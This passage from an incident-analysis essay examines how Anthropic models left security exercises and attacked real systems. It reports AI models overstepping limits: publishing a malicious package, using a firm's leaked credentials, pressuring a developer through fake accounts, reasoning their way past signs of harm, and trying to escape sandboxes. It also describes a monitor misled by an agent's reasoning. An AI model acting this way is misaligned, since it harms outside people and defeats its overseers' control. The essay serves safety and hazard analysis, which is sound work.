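| Claude Mythos 5 | A promising route to the flag led through a public software library | A simulation | Published a harmful package that 15 outside machines installed, then used a security firm's leaked credentials |

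The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Four of the seven were runs of the Opus 4.7 exercise, and all four attacked the same company. Five conditions were present every time:

- A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.
- The prompt told the model that it had no internet access.
- The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.
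- The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off.
- The model discounted signs that it had left the exercise, and pressed on.

The open connection easily passes Mackie's test for a cause, because a sealed exercise contains no real systems to attack. The missing limits probably pass too, since Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would likely have kept the models off the internet. The false sentence in the prompt is a weaker candidate. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had described as real, so a belief that the network was sealed can't explain its behaviour.

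The missing safeguards are a special case because testers have to switch them off to measure a model's hacking ability. Anthropic later found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but they would have done so almost at once, because the exercise itself requires hacking. This kind of test therefore needs some other safeguard.

Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident without the misconfiguration, after the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave it internet access for security tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes one instance in which the model used fake accounts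 to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that ended in a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six came from a single exercise. As with Waymo's freeway closures, the low average mostly reflects runs in which the dangerous combination never arose.

### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model, and alignment means the model behaves as its developers intend. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they reasonably believed everything they could reach was simulated.

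A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) changed the explanation to a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and published its account within a week. The account relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

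Further tests cast doubt on those statements. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly said this about only 1%. The model could therefore interpret most of the evidence correctly when it saw each piece alone.

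The researchers also interrupted the recorded run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later, that share had fallen to about 15%, even though there was more evidence by then that the network was real. The model acknowledged possible harm twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that the operators would not read its answer.

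The case for misalignment rests on the fact that Mythos 5 admitted it might be doing harm and did not stop. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone, but it regards its attempts to read the model's internal state as inconclusive. It also found no hidden goals and no attempt to conceal what had happened.

These break-ins needed both the open connection and the model, so the two accounts are less opposed than they sound. Asking which one was the cause repeats the old dispute over root causes. If the July account were complete, closing the connection would be enough to prevent such break-ins, but AISI's case shows what this model could do when testers left the connection open on purpose.

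So far Anthropic has mostly investigated itself. It has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. In late November, METR's list of updates contained no report on that investigation. METR had published a separate, lighter review of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on that report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

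The NTSB, an outside investigator with legal powers, investigated the Tempe crash, but AI incidents have no equivalent investigator. After a similar incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, critics objected to the limited scope of the outside inquiry. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the situation to an aircraft manufacturer restricting the investigation of its own crash (Fortune, 2026).

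### Replaying the incidents with one thing changed

Anthropic's researchers used a method called resampling to find out which conditions mattered. They cut off the record of a run near a harmful step, edited part of it and let the model continue, repeating this many times for each edit. This is one-factor-at-a-time testing, with the conditions in which the failure occurred as the baseline.

| Model | Edit to the record | Replays in which the model carried on |
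|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the network is real | About 45% |
| | A flat statement that the host is live on the public internet | 0% by the same route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the company has existed for years | 67% |
| | A notice from the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
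| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| | The company's name changed to an invented one | 100% |
| | The model's reasoning started with a statement that the company is real | 0% |

The models responded to different edits. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more proof of this did not change its behavior, but telling it that it had no permission did. With more signs of a real network, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on as often as before and stopped only when given an unambiguous statement.

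The reminder's effect also depended on its timing. Without a reminder to stay within the named systems, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the researchers inserted the reminder directly before its next step, in 55% when there was one step in between, and in 40% when there were three. Anyone who tested the reminder only at the moment of decision would greatly overestimate how long its effect lasts, which matters because the run had 1,881 actions.

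In another edit, the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model then gave up in every replay that started just after its target disappeared, but in only 40% of those that started later, after it had begun to debate whether the internet was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times with a command that did not work. A working way to quit might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents, and adding one takes almost no effort.

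Resampling also corrected the most encouraging part of the July account, which stressed that Anthropic's newest model, the research model, stopped without prompting once it realized that its target was real. In replays from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depend heavily on each other, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

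These replays have limits as causal tests. They start mid-run, after the model has already taken harmful steps, so they can't show whether the same sentence in the original prompt would have prevented those steps. Another language model judged the results. Some samples were also small. The Opus 4.7 percentages are consistent with 48 replays per edit, and by the rule of three, zero attacks in 48 replays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Most of the edits changed one thing at a time, so they could miss two cues that only have an effect together.

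Anthropic also had newer models continue the old runs. Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next harmful step in every replay of the Mythos 5 run, about half the replays of the Opus 4.7 run, and almost none of the replays of the research model's run. Testing it on only one run could have made it look safe or hopeless, depending on the run. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined in roughly 75% to 85% of the replays of each run.

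### Repeating the incidents in simulation

A better test starts from the beginning. Anthropic built exercises in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and an automated auditor simulated the surroundings. The table gives the share of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, such as planting a harmful package or deceiving a person. The second column comes from coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in.

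| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox in a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The security figures come from 150 runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 clearly did better than Mythos 5, but their rates of about 30% are no lower than that of Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company. Anthropic advises against giving the exact ranking much weight, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and the details of the auditor affect the results. The ranking also depends on the task, as it did in the manipulation experiments. Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in a third of the security exercises but never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks.

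The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The incidents depended on models stating this when it was false. A simulation can't reproduce that mistake unless it is realistic enough to pass for the real world. If it isn't, good behaviour in it is also hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' improvement.

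Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of the incidents or of misalignment this severe. It had never run a security exercise that combined conflicting signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no solution within the permitted scope. Expense is a poor excuse for this gap, because two factors, each present or absent, make only four combinations to test.

### Hazard analyses of AI developers

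Researchers had already begun to apply Leveson's control-based methods to AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues set out a way to find how people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They went through the parts of the basic control loop: the controller's way of choosing commands, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors and actuators, and the delays between them. For each part, they wrote prompts to help an analyst think of causes specific to AI. They tried the method on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

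The concept of process models fits the Claude incidents well. The prompt gave each agent a false understanding of its environment, and the agent then explained away the feedback that should have corrected it. An analyst who asked how the agent's understanding could be wrong, and what would correct it, would have come close to identifying the problem.

But Barrett and colleagues leave the alignment of the models outside their framework, so it is less useful for a model that acknowledges possible harm and continues. They also cover only a simple loop, not systems that have several agents, modify their own training or lack a single controller.

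In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a whole organisation, a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. They based the model on safety policies, risk reports and other documents that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published. They assumed the usual safeguards were in place and applied three methods to see what could still go wrong.

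The first, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), is related to STPA and is used for systems that exist only as a description. The analyst treats the published policies as the design and looks for commands without a controller, or controllers without feedback. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps. For example, the policies name nobody with the authority to pause or restrict the AI. They describe access controls and sandboxes but not who keeps the rules behind them up to date. They also name someone who can widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it.

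STPA, the second method, produced a list of eight hazards. One is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. An unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is a shutdown command that comes too late because the warning sat in a queue or the approval took too long. This can happen without any part failing. The published figures include a 30-minute monitoring delay, which is a long time for an agent that acts every few seconds.

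FRAM, which looks for trouble in ordinary variation, gave four patterns:

- Several controls loosen together over months, because the same pressure for productivity acts on all of them.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent's own code gradually becomes the standard against which reviewers judge its next piece of code.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with the code, and so checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

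The last of these anticipated a failure that Anthropic found in September. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This is a common-cause failure, because the same argument misled both the agent and the monitor that should have flagged its actions.

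Even so, the study would not have led anyone to the incidents. It covers coding agents at work and draws the system boundary around the developer's own organisation, while the break-ins happened during tests in a partner's environment. Anthropic's own security work had a similar gap. The company spent the spring of 2026 strengthening its defences, but says this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Under Leveson's rule, the partner's tests belonged inside the boundary because Anthropic could set requirements for its partners, as it has since begun to do.

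The study has other limits, most of which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. Different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Public documents describe how work is supposed to happen, but FRAM requires observing how it actually happens. Someone inside the company may well be responsible for a task that no public document assigns. Language models suggested many of the scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. FRAM also assumes that nobody is working against the controls, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades them.

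Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because no public data would support a ranking. That is honest, but it leaves developers with dozens of warnings of unknown importance. It also makes it harder to give full credit for the correct prediction about explanations, because with so many unranked scenarios, some were likely to come true.

### Denying an agent one of three properties

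People who build AI agents often use a much simpler rule, which takes a few minutes to apply. It addresses attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Language models cannot reliably tell such instructions from their owner's. The software developer Simon Willison named the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025:

**data theft = private data AND untrusted content AND outside communication**

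The rule is to deny the agent at least one of the three properties, which rules out only one of their eight possible combinations. An agent that reads strangers' web pages can work without access to the company's files. An agent that needs those files can read only material that trusted staff have written. An agent that needs both the web pages and the files can summarize them for a person but cannot send anything out.

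In fault-tree terms, the three properties form a minimal cut set. As with the Therac-25's cut-off circuit, the designer doesn't need to predict the trigger, which here is the wording of the hidden instructions. This makes the rule far more dependable than a filter meant to recognize malicious text.

Its most obvious drawback is that it makes agents less useful, since an assistant that answers email needs all three properties. It also covers only theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and can delete files is dangerous even if it holds no secrets and can't send anything. Several agents can also recreate the combination together if one reads the private files and passes them to another with internet access.

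The Claude incidents expose two further weaknesses in the rule. According to their documents, the exercises had neither private data nor outside communication, and lacking either one would have been enough to comply. But the outside connection was in fact open, and the models then found private data that nobody had given them. The rule treats the three properties as fixed features of a design, but a capable agent can acquire one that it lacks.

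The rule works better on the security firm whose credentials Mythos 5 obtained. The firm's scanner had all three properties because it installed unknown packages, held credentials for a live database and could send data out. Removing any one of them would have prevented the leak.

### Foresight and hindsight

In hindsight, every condition behind the incidents looks like a warning, so a fair assessment has to be based on what an analyst could have found beforehand and which check would have found it.

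| Condition | Could an analyst have found it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Open internet connection | Yes, by trying to connect from every machine in the exercise |
| Real company with almost the same name | Yes, by searching for the name |
| Target that switches off after 24 hours | Yes, by comparing this with how long a run can last |
| Command for giving up does not work | Yes, by trying it |
| Models that overstep boundaries to finish a task | Partly, from milder cases |
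| Strength of Mythos 5's biased reasoning | Hardly, because nobody was measuring it |
| Outside scanner that leaks its credentials | No |

The middle rows depend partly on hindsight, but the first does not. An exercise has hundreds of details, and the 24-hour limit stands out only because we know what followed. In contrast, a fault tree for "agent attacks a real system" would have contained a cut set of only two events: the connection is open, and the agent uses it. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The agent's task was to attack whatever stood between it and the flag, so no careful analyst would have given the second event a low probability.

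The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Anthropic had also described milder recklessness in earlier reports on its models. So the general behaviour was foreseeable, although its extent in Mythos 5 was not.

The January run is the best evidence that this analysis is not pure hindsight. The early version of Opus 4.6 was working in the same partner's environment and found the same way out that the research model found later. It tried to give up eight times, and a simple program could have counted those attempts. But Anthropic reviewed only a sample of such transcripts, and nobody noticed this one until August. The run resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse 18 months before Three Mile Island. If someone had read the January transcript and closed the connection, the other three incidents could not have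 happened as they did.

Perrow's reply about Davis-Besse also applies to reading transcripts, because one transcript is easy to overlook among many. Anthropic's July search for this kind of event missed the set of transcripts that contained it. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious. The reply does not apply to testing the connection, which did not depend on finding one record among millions.

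Anthropic's new rules for its partners are roughly what an STPA would have recommended. Testers must verify before each evaluation that the exercise is sealed and that the task has a solution. A monitor must watch the run and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope. The prompt must state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the claim is false and misleads the model about where it is, but the instruction still applies.

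One decision was harder to judge at the time. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included some early training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it has failed instead of working around an obstacle, and the other left them out. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Later experiments suggest that such tasks reduce biased reasoning considerably, and the company now considers it a mistake to have removed them. A hazard analysis could have shown the people making the decision that, in some of the tests ahead, the model's own restraint would be the only safeguard left if the network was open. It could not have given them the results of the later experiments.
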